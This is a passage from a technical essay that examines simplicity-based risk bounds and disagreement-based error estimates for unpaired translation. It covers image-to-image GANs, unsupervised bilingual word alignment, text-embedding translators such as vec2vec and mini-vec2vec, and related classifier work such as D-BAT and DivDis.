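$$\mathcal F_k=\{h\in H_k:\ \mathrm{disc}(h\circ D_A,D_B)\le\epsilon_0\},$$

where $H_k$ contains the networks with at most $k$ layers. Every network in $H_k$ is also in $H_{k+1}$, and it either passes the threshold or it doesn't, so $\mathcal F_k\subset\mathcal F_{k+1}$. A larger set can't have a smaller maximum, and therefore

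$$\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F_k}R[h_1,h_2]\le\sup_{h_2\in\mathcal F_{k+1}}R[h_1,h_2].$$

This compares the same $h_1$ at two depths, but a deeper network will usually learn a different mapping. Suppose that $\mathcal F_k$ contains two mappings at squared distance 1 from each other, and the extra layer adds only the mapping halfway between them. If training returns the halfway mapping, the disagreement falls from 1 to 1/4. Adding layers can't reduce the largest disagreement between any two members. The inclusion also depends on counting networks with *at most* $k$ layers, but the experiments trained networks with exactly $k$ layers, and a deep convolutional network with a narrow middle may be unable to copy a shallow one.

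The disagreement also need not rise with depth, even though it can't fall. On the uniform interval, if $h$ fits perfectly then so does $1-h$, and flipping the output needs no extra layer. These two fits disagree by $\mathbb E\,(2h-1)^2=\tfrac13$, the most that any two perfect fits can. The disagreement is therefore exactly a third at every depth, whichever perfect fit the network learns, so in this example it gives no reason to prefer a shallow network.

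A small change to the example supports the hypothesis better. Suppose both domains have density $2x$ on the interval, so large values are more common. The mirror image no longer fits, but $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ does, because it reverses the order of the values and rescales them nonlinearly to match the density. A network without hidden layers can represent only straight lines, so its only exact solution is $x$. A deep network can approximate both solutions, whose mean squared difference is $1-\pi/4$, or about 0.21. Extra depth therefore adds ambiguity here, as Galanti and colleagues expect.

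In 2021, they changed the definition of $\mathcal F_k$. The threshold is now relative to the best fit at each depth:

$$\mathcal F_k=\Big\{h\in H_k:\ \mathrm{disc}(h\circ S_A,S_B)\le c\inf_{h^*\in H_k}\mathrm{disc}(h^*\circ S_A,S_B)\Big\}.$$

A class of deeper networks may fit better, which lowers the threshold and can exclude mappings that qualified before. The paper's experiments on turning male faces into female ones used $c=2$. If we treat the reported discrepancies as the best possible at each depth, the threshold is about 1.04 at four layers, 0.41 at six and 0.18 at eight. The six-layer mapping, which the researchers thought had the best alignment, had a discrepancy of 0.203. It would no longer qualify at eight layers, even though a network of that depth could compute the same function.

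With the relative threshold, disagreement can fall even when $h_1$ doesn't change, because the mapping furthest from $h_1$ may be among those removed. The 2021 paper still states that disagreement increases with depth, but the theorem doesn't imply this, so it is now an empirical claim.

Even if the disagreement does rise with depth, choosing the smallest adequate depth is a rule of thumb, because the sum of a rising and a falling quantity can be lowest in the middle. The falling quantity is the distance from the intended mapping to its nearest neighbour in $\mathcal F_k$. With a fixed threshold, this distance can only shrink as $k$ grows, which favours deeper networks by an amount that nobody can measure. The advice follows only if we assume that the distance is already small at the smallest adequate depth, which is the Occam's razor property again.

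The theorem isn't specific to depth, either, because $\mathcal F$ contains the mappings a training procedure may return, and anything that makes training consistent lowers the disagreement between them. In the small CycleGAN problem studied by de Bézenac and colleagues, larger initial weights made the results vary more between runs. A deep network that starts close to the identity and always learns the same mapping could have a very low bound.

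### Does the intended mapping still have to be simple?

Galanti and colleagues say the approximation term is an improvement because the 2021 bound no longer relies on a shallow network being able to approximate $y$. Their first reason is that if the discriminator that is zero everywhere belongs to $C$, then $K$ is at most the average distance between $h$ and $y$, so an $h$ close to $y$ is enough to make $K$ small. Their second is that $K$ can shrink further as $C$ gets richer.

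The claim can't be right if the bound is to be useful. Suppose the bound guarantees that a $k$-layer network $h_1$ has a risk of at most 0.01. Then $h_1$ approximates $y$ to within 0.01. If no $k$-layer network can do this, no correct theorem can give that guarantee, whatever terms it contains.

The proof bounds the distance from $y$ to the chosen member of $\mathcal F$ by $2\,\mathrm{disc}+2L\,K$, so assuming that these terms are small still assumes that the distance is small, up to constants. The theorem replaces this distance, which appears in the lemma and can't be measured, with a partly measurable quantity that is at least as large, up to the same constants. Its bound is therefore never much tighter than the lemma's.

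Richer discriminators don't get round this. If $h$ fits perfectly, its discrepancy is zero and the same inequality gives

$$K(h,d;y)\ge\frac{R[h,y]}{2L}$$

for every allowed discriminator. On the disc, the error of the 60-degree rotation has a component that always points the same way around the centre. A function with that slope would rise all the way round a circle and end up higher than it started, so no such function exists. The best choice leaves $K=1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58, however rich $C$ is. This is the error that the 2018 theorem missed. In general, $K$ can be much smaller than the distance between $h$ and $y$ when a discriminator can detect the difference, as with the constant $\tfrac12$. It can't vanish when the outputs look right and the alignment is wrong.

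No proof could remove the term altogether. In the two worlds described at the start, with intended mappings $y$ and $P\circ y$, everything a learner can measure is the same, but its $h_1$ has a risk of at least $\tfrac14R[y,P\circ y]$ in one of them. A correct bound must therefore either be at least that large in both worlds or include a quantity that differs between them, which can't be computed from the data.

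On the interval with density $2x$, for example, a learner without hidden layers that fits perfectly always returns $x$. Its risk is zero if the intended map is $x$, but about 0.21 if the intended map is $\sqrt{1-x^2}$, which is nearly four times the risk of always guessing the average. The disagreement and the discrepancy are zero in both cases.

Domain adaptation, where a learner has labels in one domain and must predict them in another (the target domain), has the same difficulty. Its bounds typically add up the error on the labelled domain, the difference between the two input distributions, and a term for how much the labels in the two domains disagree. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) says that good adaptation is possible if that last term is small, but that without labels in the target domain we "cannot control or estimate it". *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes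 an example in which the input distributions are close and the error on the labelled domain is low, but predictions in the target domain are still poor. Unpaired mapping is worse off because it has no labelled domain.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) sets the sensible standard that a practical guarantee may use only observed data and assumptions about how the domains are related. By that standard, a small $K$ is an assumption, which Galanti and colleagues support with experiments on datasets where they had the pairs. But someone who has pairs doesn't need the bound, because Hoeffding's inequality can limit the risk directly. With 1,000 random pairs not used in training and a loss scaled to between 0 and 1, the risk is at most the average loss on those pairs plus 0.04, with 95% confidence.

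Assumptions of this kind can still be worth making if we have independent reasons for them. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) study how to match the internal representations of two models of the same data. They measure distance along the surface on which the data lie, so the correct matching must preserve distance if both models represent that surface faithfully. They prove that only one matching preserves both distance and distribution if and only if the identity is the only symmetry of the surface that leaves the data distribution unchanged. A uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ doesn't meet this condition, because reflecting the interval leaves the distribution unchanged. The density $2x$ on the same interval does, and in general an arbitrarily small bump in the density is enough to break a symmetry.

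This would rule out $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ because that mapping changes distances, regardless of the number of layers. The theorems of Shrestha and Fu on labelled groups, and of Shrestha and colleagues on a single known pair, also leave only the intended mapping. In the lemma's terms, they shrink $\mathcal F$ to $y$ alone, so the disagreement and the distance to the nearest neighbour are both zero. Each theorem also needs an assumption about the task, but a user can judge whether that assumption is plausible for cells or shoes much more easily than whether the errors of an unknown network resemble the slope of a discriminator.

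### In what sense is it an Occam bound?

The Rademacher complexity terms in the 2021 theorem refer to $H$, the whole class from which all the candidate networks come, and not to the networks of the chosen depth. If a researcher compares networks of 4 to 14 layers, these terms are the same for all of them. Unlike the complexity terms in classical risk bounds, they therefore don't give a simpler hypothesis a tighter guarantee. The ambiguity also remains as the number of samples grows, even though these terms vanish.

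Any preference for small classes must therefore come from the disagreement term, which measures how far apart the surviving mappings are, not how complicated they are. A million deep networks that compute nearly the same function have low disagreement, while the two straight lines $x$ and $1-x$ have the highest disagreement possible on the uniform interval. Limiting the depth helps only when it removes mappings far from the intended one and keeps at least one close to it.

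Unpaired data can't reveal a badly chosen class, so the classes have to be ordered correctly. If the smallest class that fits leaves out the intended mapping, its members may still fit very well and barely disagree, and only $K$ will be large. The theorem is therefore a conditional Occam bound. If a small class contains a good answer and its members agree, then any of them is a good answer.

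## Can the bound predict the error without paired data?

In 2018, Benaim and colleagues turned the disagreement term of the risk bound into a practical test. They train one network to translate, then a second that fits about as well but translates as differently as possible, and use the distance between the two to estimate the error. If this works, people can choose a network's settings without looking at its outputs or knowing any of the right answers.

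### Training a network to disagree

Let $h_1$ be an ordinary translation network. Its ideal opponent $h_2$ would solve

$$\max_{h_2}\ R_{S_A}[h_1,h_2]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{disc}(h_2\circ S_A,S_B)\le\epsilon .$$

Training can't easily enforce a hard limit, so Benaim and colleagues turn it into a penalty. They maximise $R_{S_A}[h_1,h_2]+\mu\,(\epsilon-\mathrm{disc})$ for some $\mu>0$. Dividing by $\mu$, reversing the sign and dropping the constant gives the objective for $h_2$,

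$$\min_{h_2}\ \big\{\mathrm{disc}(h_2\circ S_A,S_B)-\lambda\,R_{S_A}[h_1,h_2]\big\},\qquad \lambda=1/\mu .$$

Neither part needs pairs, because the risk here compares what the two networks do with the same photograph.

If $\lambda$ is too small, training does little to push $h_2$ away from $h_1$, and if it is too large, $h_2$ stops producing convincing drawings. Benaim and colleagues set $\lambda$ once per dataset, using the default architecture and choosing the largest value that kept the discrepancy below 0.2. In 2021, Galanti and colleagues also trained a separate ordinary network and rejected any version of $h_2$ whose discrepancy was more than twice that network's.

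### Uses of the estimate

For early stopping, the procedure updates both networks after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and records their disagreement. At the end, it returns the version of $h_1$ from the epoch with the lowest disagreement.

To choose a depth, it trains a pair of networks at each depth, discards the depths at which $h_1$ fits badly, and returns the $h_1$ with the lowest disagreement. The simplicity hypothesis implies a slightly different rule, which is to choose the shallowest network that fits. The two rules agree only if disagreement is lowest at that depth.

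The estimate can also apply to a single photograph $x$, where $h_2$ only has to differ from $h_1$ on $x$. Benaim and colleagues gave $x$ half the weight of the whole training set so that $h_2$ would learn this quickly. Every photograph needs its own $h_2$, so this takes a lot of computation. They expect the distance from the intended mapping to its nearest neighbour to be small here, because a network can usually get one photograph right without disturbing the rest. But for the same reason, another network can get that photograph completely wrong. In a set of 10,000 photographs, changing one output moves a discriminator's average by at most 1/10,000 of its range. A perfect search over very flexible networks would therefore give nearly every photograph the same, useless estimate, so the method needs networks that can't easily change their output on one photograph alone.

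Finally, the estimate can guide a search over several settings at once. Hyperband, a search method from supervised learning, trains many configurations briefly, then trains the ones with the lowest validation error for longer. Benaim and colleagues replaced the validation error with the disagreement. A configuration that learns almost nothing could do well on this score, since two barely trained networks may both produce the same grey blur. Galanti and colleagues later added the discrepancy of $h_1$ to the score, which should prevent this.

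They also adapted early stopping to tasks with several right answers. The shared encoder trains to reduce the disagreement while the decoder of $h_2$ trains to increase it. In the sample images, which are the only evidence for this method, shoes and handbags became more realistic and matched their drawings better as the estimate fell.

### Tests with hidden pairs

Benaim and colleagues ran their main tests on five datasets for which they had the true pairs but withheld them from the networks. The networks had to turn shoes and handbags into edge drawings, street scenes (from the Cityscapes dataset) and building façades into label diagrams, and aerial photographs into maps. The tests covered DiscoGAN and DistanceGAN, which replaces the round trip with a penalty for changing the relative distances between images. The table shows the correlation between the estimate and the true error, measured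 across the epochs of a run, depths, or individual images.

| Task | Epochs: DiscoGAN | Epochs: DistanceGAN | Epochs: CycleGAN | Depths: DiscoGAN | Depths: DistanceGAN | Images: DiscoGAN | Images: DistanceGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Handbags | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street scenes | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
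| Façades | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Maps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The CycleGAN column comes from the 2021 paper, which also repeats the earlier correlations across epochs to two decimal places. The 2021 paper describes squared distances on test images, however, while the 2018 paper describes absolute differences on training images. We should probably count the matching correlations as one set of results. The 2021 estimate also includes a discrepancy term, but it can't affect the correlation because it is constant within a run.

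Across epochs, the estimate did worst on façades with all three systems, which Benaim and colleagues put down to the ambiguity of that task.

The losses that the networks already minimise were mostly much poorer predictors of the true error. For DiscoGAN on maps, for example, the two round-trip errors had correlations of 0.20 and −0.14 with the true error across epochs. In one case, DiscoGAN on façades, a round-trip error did better than the disagreement, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.85. The researchers overlook this case when they write that no other loss did as well.

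Hyperband selected three layers in nine of eleven searches, two for DiscoGAN on handbags, and four for DistanceGAN on street scenes. These numbers presumably count the layers in each half of the network, since a symmetrical network can't have three in total. Three would then mean six in total, the depth with the best alignment on faces. The researchers found that the full search always gave a significantly lower error than varying the depth alone.

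### Falling curves and small samples

Benaim and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-16}$ for most of the correlations across epochs. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated, and the usual formula assumes independent observations. Successive epochs of one run are far from independent, because the network changes only slightly from one epoch to the next. A run with hundreds of epochs therefore contains much less evidence than hundreds of separate networks would.

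Two quantities can also correlate highly just because they share a trend. If one falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line and the other is its square, their correlation is 0.97. The true error, the disagreement and the round-trip errors all tend to fall as networks learn to generate images. This may be why the correlations for round-trip errors reached 0.76 or more on shoes and handbags with DiscoGAN.

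Some of the CycleGAN p-values can't be right, because on the maps dataset a correlation of 0.01 has a smaller p-value than a correlation of −0.39, though both should come from the same epochs.

For early stopping, it would be more useful to know how much the method reduces the error. Benaim and colleagues define the "regret" as the true error at the chosen epoch minus the lowest true error in the run, but they suggest reading it off their graphs and give no table. A comparison with stopping at the last epoch would also help, because if the error falls throughout the run, the bound can have a correlation near 1 with the error without the method improving on the last epoch.

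The correlations across depths don't have the problem of successive epochs, since each depth is trained separately. But each correlation covers only a few depths, probably between five and eight judging by the p-values. With seven depths, an observed correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.98. All ten correlations were high, which is reassuring. Even so, a correlation can be high whether the error rose or fell as layers were added, and the simplicity hypothesis holds only if the error rises beyond the minimal depth.

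The evidence from individual images is the most persuasive. All the images in a test go through the same $h_1$, so progress in training can't produce the correlation. Judging by the p-values, most of these tests used between 15 and 45 images. The weakest correlation, 0.51, means the estimate accounts for about a quarter of the variation in error, which is too little to rely on for a particular photograph, but the strongest correlations would be useful.

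### Missing the worst alternative

The bound requires the largest disagreement with any network that fits. Training finds one such network through a non-convex search, which can get stuck at a solution far from the best. The resulting estimate can therefore be too low, so it does not guarantee a limit on the error. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that they only estimate the bound. They also leave out the constant factors in their theorem, which would multiply the disagreement by three.

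On the line segment, suppose $h_1$ has learned $x$. The furthest alternative is $1-x$. If $h_2$ is also close to $x$, moving in a straight line towards $1-x$ would take it through the constant $\tfrac12$, which fits very badly. It may therefore stay near $x$ and disagree very little with $h_1$. If the intended mapping is $1-x$, the true error is $1/3$.

But a better search wouldn't necessarily make a better predictor. A perfect search would return $1/3$ whether $h_1$ was right or wrong. More generally, let $D$ be the largest distance between any two networks that fit, measured by absolute differences. Every network that fits has an alternative at least $D/2$ away, because two networks both closer to it than that couldn't be $D$ apart. So once $h_1$ fits, the exact disagreement stays between $D/2$ and $D$ for the rest of the run, and it can't approach zero as the true error does unless $D$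 is tiny. If the estimate falls by more than half after that point, the search must be missing some alternatives.

So the method may work for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. An opponent that can only make limited changes to a translation will probably change the parts that training has settled least, and those may well be the parts $h_1$ gets wrong.

### How large is the term that the estimate leaves out?

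The estimate also ignores the approximation term $K$, which is small when some discriminator's slope nearly matches the error of a network that fits. Galanti and colleagues used the hidden pairs to check whether ignoring $K$ is safe. They trained a translation network and a discriminator together to make $K$ small, and separately trained a network to make the average distance $\mathbb E\,\|h(x)-y(x)\|$ small, keeping the networks' usual losses in both cases. They tested DistanceGAN on shoes, DiscoGAN on handbags and CycleGAN on street scenes, with discriminators of 10, 200 and 500 channels per layer. In every case $K$ was well below the average distance, and it shrank as the discriminator got wider. The paper reports these results only as curves.

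Part of this result was guaranteed, because even a constant discriminator brings $K$ down to the average distance. The measured values may also be lower than the theorem allows, because the theorem limits the discriminator's greatest curvature anywhere in the target region, while the experiment limited only its average curvature at the correct drawings. The translation network learned from true pairs, so unpaired training might never produce it. The proof multiplies $K$ by six times the largest distance between two images, so a $K$ that is small compared with the average distance may still be too large to ignore.

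### Simplicity or only disagreement?

Benaim and colleagues concluded that their success "supports the recent hypothesis that simplicity plays a key role in unsupervised learning". The tests support part of that hypothesis. When small networks agreed, they were usually close to the truth, as we would expect if the intended mapping is among those that small networks find. This is some evidence for the Occam's razor property on these five datasets.

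But nothing in the procedure measures simplicity, and disagreement is informative without it. For classifiers that choose between two labels, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an exact relation:

$$\text{average error}=\Pr[\text{both wrong}]+\tfrac12\Pr[\text{they disagree}] .$$

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of examples, their average error is at least 5%, however complicated they are. We can measure their disagreement without labels, but not the mistakes they share. Similarly, for two translation networks, the triangle inequality implies that one of them has a risk of at least half their disagreement. A large disagreement therefore proves that at least one network has a high risk, but a small disagreement suggests low risk only if the networks are unlikely to share the same wrong alignment.

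The five tasks make a shared mistake of that sort less likely. In all of them, each part of the correct output is in the same place as the matching part of the input, which suits convolutional networks and any tendency to keep things in place. Rotated shoes would be a harder test. The Hyperband results suggest that the error depends on more than depth, because adjusting the batch size and learning rate lowered it further, and neither changes which functions a network can represent.

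### Disagreement as a way to find other solutions

Later researchers have mostly applied the idea to classifiers that have labels for one dataset and must work on another. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train one classifier normally, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples from elsewhere. Their method, D-BAT, is meant to counter the preference for simple solutions. In one test, the training images were handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label as well as their shape did. For example, every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. A classifier trained normally learned the colour, which is simpler, and its accuracy on test images with random colours was 12.3%, close to guessing among ten digits. The better of the two D-BAT classifiers reached 90.2%.

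The simplest solution that fit the training data was therefore the wrong one. Pagliardini and colleagues still think the right one is likely to be among the few simplest. They also note that the method can fail if the unlabelled examples are easy to tell from the training data, because the second classifier can then keep using colour and reverse its answers only on the unlabelled examples.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train several classifiers to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled data. Simply rewarding disagreement could produce a classifier that always gives the opposite answer, which would rely on the same features. Their method, DivDis, then requests labels for the examples where the classifiers differ most and keeps the classifier that gets the most right. They tested it on pictures of birds where every waterbird in the training set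 appears over water and every landbird over land. With two classifiers and 16 extra labels, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Using extra labels to choose between two independently trained classifiers gave only 36.0%, so the labels helped only when one of the candidates had learned to recognise the bird. DivDis therefore still needed labels to choose between the alternatives it found, just as the work on unpaired translation needed a known pair.

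Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, return to predicting error. They train a critic $h'$ to agree with a classifier $h$ on the labelled dataset $S$ and disagree with it on the new dataset $T$. Apart from sampling error, their bound is

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\le \mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h')-\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h') ,$$

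where $\mathrm{dis}$ is the share of examples on which the two differ. It holds if the true labels don't produce a larger gap than the critic does. The critics are linear, so this is a simplicity assumption, and Rosenfeld and Garg say so openly: if every reasonably simple labelling implies a low error, a low error is more likely than a very complex truth. Across many shifts between image datasets, the bound held in 99% of cases when the critic worked from the classifier's output scores. It held in only 75% when the classifier had trained adversarially to make the two datasets look alike, because that training also removes the differences that a critic needs.

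Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the training objectives in this line of work can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. Their replacement objective found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A linear critic on fixed features is far easier to train than an image-translation network with its own discriminator, so the estimates for unpaired translation probably fall further short of the largest disagreement.

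## Does limiting a network select a solution in other unsupervised tasks?

Most of the evidence for the simplicity hypothesis comes from translating images, and much of it from the people who proposed the idea. Other researchers have limited networks in other tasks where many solutions fit the data. Only one of these tests varies the number of layers. The rest allow only linear functions, make part of the network narrower, or penalise networks with longer descriptions, so they are evidence about simplicity in general more than about depth.

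### Matching words with one matrix

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Embeddings trained separately on English and Spanish text have unrelated coordinates. The task is to find, without a dictionary, the map that sends each English word to its Spanish translation, such as "cat" to "gato". This is unpaired translation with words in place of photographs, and it has the same ambiguity.

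Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, allowed the map to be only a single $300\times300$ matrix $W$, which they trained against a discriminator with two hidden layers. They also kept $W$ close to orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection that preserves all distances. After each training step they applied

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,(WW^\top)W,\qquad \beta=0.01,$$

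which leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged and pulls other matrices towards one. Once the clouds roughly matched, they collected pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these guesses as a dictionary, and computed the orthogonal matrix that fit them best.

The matrix fitted without a dictionary picked a correct translation from 200,000 Spanish words for 81.7% of English test words. The same kind of matrix fitted to a real dictionary of 5,000 words scored 81.4%. For more distant languages, the matrix fitted with a dictionary did better, scoring 51.7% against 44.0% for Russian and 42.7% against 32.5% for Chinese.

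A matrix has depth zero in Galanti and colleagues' theory, so matrices are about the simplest class possible. Restricting the map to a matrix rules out nearly all shuffles of individual words but still allows every rotation, and if the clouds were round Gaussians, every rotation would fit. Only the shape of the clouds can therefore narrow down the rotations. Conneau and colleagues also tried matching only the averages and the spread of the two clouds, which failed. This isn't surprising, because even if the spread is different along each of the 300 main axes, a map can still flip any of them, which leaves $2^{300}$ candidates. The discriminator could use finer details of the shape.

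They didn't try a deeper map without a dictionary, so we don't know whether the limit was necessary. Earlier work by Mikolov and colleagues found that multilayer networks did no better than a matrix. This suggests the right map is nearly linear, which is the Occam's razor property for this task. But that work used 5,000 known word pairs, which would have kept a deeper network aligned anyway.

### The right class, the wrong matrix

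Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on more languages. For comparison, they also fitted a matrix starting from words spelled the same in both languages, such as names. The last column shows how differently the words in the two languages connect to their nearest neighbours.

| English to | No known pairs (% correct) | Starting from identical words (% correct) | Difference between neighbour graphs |
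|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

For Greek, Estonian and Finnish, there are matrices that translate 28% to 43% of the words, but training without pairs usually missed them. In roughly one run in ten, these languages did about as well as Turkish, so part of the problem is the search. We don't have the discrepancies of the failed runs, so we can't tell whether the matrices they found were rival solutions or bad fits. Either way, it wasn't enough for the class to be small and contain a decent answer. Using more text didn't help either, as the score was still zero with a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words.

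The method is also sensitive to how the embeddings are made. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish embedding with a different standard algorithm, the English-to-Spanish score fell from 81.89% to 0.00%, although the new vectors captured word similarity about as well as the old ones. Training the two embeddings on different subject areas, such as parliamentary debates in one language and medical texts in the other, also brought the score close to zero. The correct translations had not changed, but the two clouds no longer had the same shape, which violated the method's assumption that the intended mapping turns one distribution into the other.

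One of their experiments does change the size of the map. With embeddings of 40 numbers instead of 300, the orthogonal matrix has 780 free parameters instead of 44,850. Finnish rose from 0.09% to 15.33%, Estonian from zero to 13.53% and Greek from 0.07% to 24.17%, while Spanish fell to 50.33% and Turkish to 22.03%. The gains look like what the simplicity hypothesis predicts, with the smaller map finding alignments that the larger one missed. But shrinking the embeddings changes the data as well as the map. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) found that the neighbour graphs of two languages become more alike when the embeddings have fewer dimensions. To test the effect of the map's size alone, we would have to restrict the matrix and leave the embeddings at 300 numbers.

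Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, found that the assumption of equal distances holds less well as languages become more distantly related. They relaxed the assumption, used some known word pairs to make up for the extra freedom, and got the best results at the time on 15 of 18 language pairs. *IsoVec* (2022) instead changes how the embeddings are trained, to make the two spaces more similar in shape. If the intended mapping isn't in the smallest class, someone has to supply pairs for a larger class or change the domains until the smallest class contains the mapping.

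### A nonlinear network and a rotation on the same task

Text embeddings represent whole passages as vectors, just as word embeddings represent words. Each model has its own coordinates, so one model's vectors can't be used directly with another. A translator between these coordinates would let someone who steals a database of vectors recover information about the private documents that were embedded.

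In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a translator, vec2vec, from nonlinear multilayer networks. It learns from a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. Besides the adversarial loss, it uses a round-trip loss and a penalty for changing the inner products between embeddings. Across 20 translations between five models, the share of translated vectors that were closest to the right passage among 8,192 candidates ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Six translations were easy, since leaving the vectors unchanged already scored at least 0.99, but that baseline scored zero on the other 14.

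In one of the hard cases, translating from the model GTE to the model GTR, removing either the round trip or the inner-product penalty cut the share from 0.91 to 0.00. So the nonlinear network apparently needed more than the adversarial loss, as the simplicity hypothesis would predict for a large network. But training was very unstable. In a separate test on two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 0.80 within ten epochs. Judging by their count of trained models, Jha and colleagues trained each of five reduced versions once, and all five scored zero. If the full method also succeeded only one time in five, five failures in a row would happen by chance about a third of the time.

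The inner-product penalty makes vec2vec less flexible. Two sets of vectors with identical inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so a network that satisfied the penalty perfectly would act on the data like an orthogonal matrix, however many layers it had.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, used a nearly orthogonal matrix from the start and dropped adversarial training. The method works as follows:

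1. Sort the passages in each space into 20 clusters and calculate how similar the cluster centres are to one another.
2. Match the centres across the two spaces so that these similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times to average out mistakes.
3. Describe every passage by its similarity to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 passages in the other space whose descriptions are closest.
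4. Fit an orthogonal matrix to these guessed pairs, then use it to make better guesses and fit again.

This method scored at least 0.96 on all 20 translations. From GTR to a model called E5, for example, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.84 for vec2vec. It was clearly worse than vec2vec only from Stella to GTR, where it scored 0.96 against 1.00. It needed about 26,000 vectors per model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Three repeated runs gave almost the same results.

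Here a much more limited function did as well as a flexible one or better, and far more reliably. But Dar changed the training method along with the function, so we don't know which change made the difference. Training a single matrix with vec2vec's losses, or a nonlinear network on Dar's guessed pairs, would separate the two effects. With 20 clusters, the method often settled on a worse solution for GTR and GTE, so Dar used 30. Dar presumably needed the true pairs to notice this, which makes it much like choosing a network's depth by looking at its translations.

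*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using recordings of people's brain responses to images. The researchers found a rotation between each pair of people's responses without matching the images. They then required these rotations to come from one rotation per person into a shared space, so that mapping one person's responses to another's gives the same result directly or through a third person. This raised the share of correct matches across 56 directed pairs from 0.78 to 0.82. The requirement reduces the number of possible solutions, but the researchers attribute the improvement to combining the pairs, which averages out noise.

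### Rotations that are too simple

A rotation can also be too limited. Syrota and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and then rebuild it. They then matched the codes of one model to those of the other. Some pairs shared an assumption about how the codes are distributed (the prior), and others didn't. The table shows how often the top match was the same image, among 10,000 test images for digits and clothing and 19,962 for faces.

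| Images | Priors | Rigid map fitted to true pairs | Best earlier method without pairs or labels | New nonlinear method without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | both Gaussian | 0.955 | 0.941 | 0.967 |
| Clothing | different | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.871 |
| Faces | both Gaussian | 0.993 | 0.567 | 0.804 |

When the two models of clothing images had different priors, a rigid map failed even with the true pairs, because no rotation comes close to the intended mapping. The nonlinear map did much better without any pairs. It was required to preserve distances along the surface on which the images lie. Those distances are roughly the same in two models even when their codes look very different. The useful restriction was therefore on what the map had to preserve, and a simpler function would have done worse.

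A rigid map is good enough for the faces, as the 0.993 shows, but the new method still failed in 7 of 35 attempts across all the combinations of priors. In each failure, it matched between 87% and 99% of the faces to their own mirror images and at most 11% to themselves. Flipping a face preserves distances and hardly changes the distribution, so neither requirement rules out this error. DiscoGAN made the same mistake with cars.

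### One image at different depths

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, varied the number of layers in networks trained to reproduce their input. They used a single training example, an image of a handwritten 7. This is technically supervised learning, since the network is given the correct output for that image, but the example leaves the network's outputs for other images almost entirely undetermined. The identity function and a constant function that always returns the 7 both fit the example perfectly.

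Convolutional networks with up to five layers (ten, according to the paper's abstract) learned something close to the identity. Networks of intermediate depth acted like edge detectors, and 20-layer networks output the 7 whatever the input was. Outside image translation, this is the most direct support for a preference for shallow networks.

Some of this result follows from what a shallow network can compute. Each layer used filters of 5 by 5 pixels, so information travels at most two pixels per layer. On a blank image, a convolutional network gets information about position only from the edges. After five layers, that information has travelled ten pixels, so the middle 8 by 8 block of the 28-by-28 output must be a single shade, and the network can't draw a 7 there. The information needs seven layers to reach the centre. Limiting the depth therefore removes the constant function from the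 class and leaves the identity, which is how the limit should work under the simplicity hypothesis.

But the experiments with fully connected networks, where every output depends on every pixel, don't fit this explanation. Stacking linear layers without a bottleneck adds nothing to what the network can compute, since a product of matrices is another matrix. Yet deep linear networks tended towards the constant function and single-layer ones did not. Depth changed the solution by changing the training. The single-layer network didn't learn the identity either. Zhang and colleagues proved that it learns

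$$f(x)=\Pi_\parallel(x)+R\,\Pi_\perp(x),$$

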